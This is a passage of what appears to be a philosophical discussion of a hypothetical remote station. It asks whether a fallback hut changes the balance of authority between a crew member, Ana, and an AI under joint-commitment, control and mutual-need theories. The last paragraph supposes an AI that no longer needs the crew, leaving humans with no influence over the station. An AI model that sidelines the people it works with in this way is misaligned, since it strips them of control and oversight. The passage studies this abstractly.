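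For those who think that acting together shares authority, having the hut to fall back on makes the partnership more credible, because Ana no longer seems to be cooperating out of fear of the cold. But on Margaret Gilbert's theory, if Ana and the AI have jointly committed themselves to a plan, being able to leave for the hut does not give her the right to abandon it. The hut also gives her no say in the plan if she stays.

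Those who think authority lies with whoever controls the AI would ask who controls the hut. If the programme can lock its door remotely or decides how much fuel goes into it, Ana has only moved from depending on one thing the programme controls to depending on another. She would be better off if the crew held the key and could measure the fuel themselves before the last aircraft left. Even then, the programme would decide what the AI did in the main building.

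The fallback matters most on the view that authority is shared only while each side needs the other, because it leaves Ana better off if she and the AI stop cooperating. She can hold out for better terms as long as the AI needs the crew. Once the AI no longer needs them, the hut would keep her alive but give her no influence over the station.
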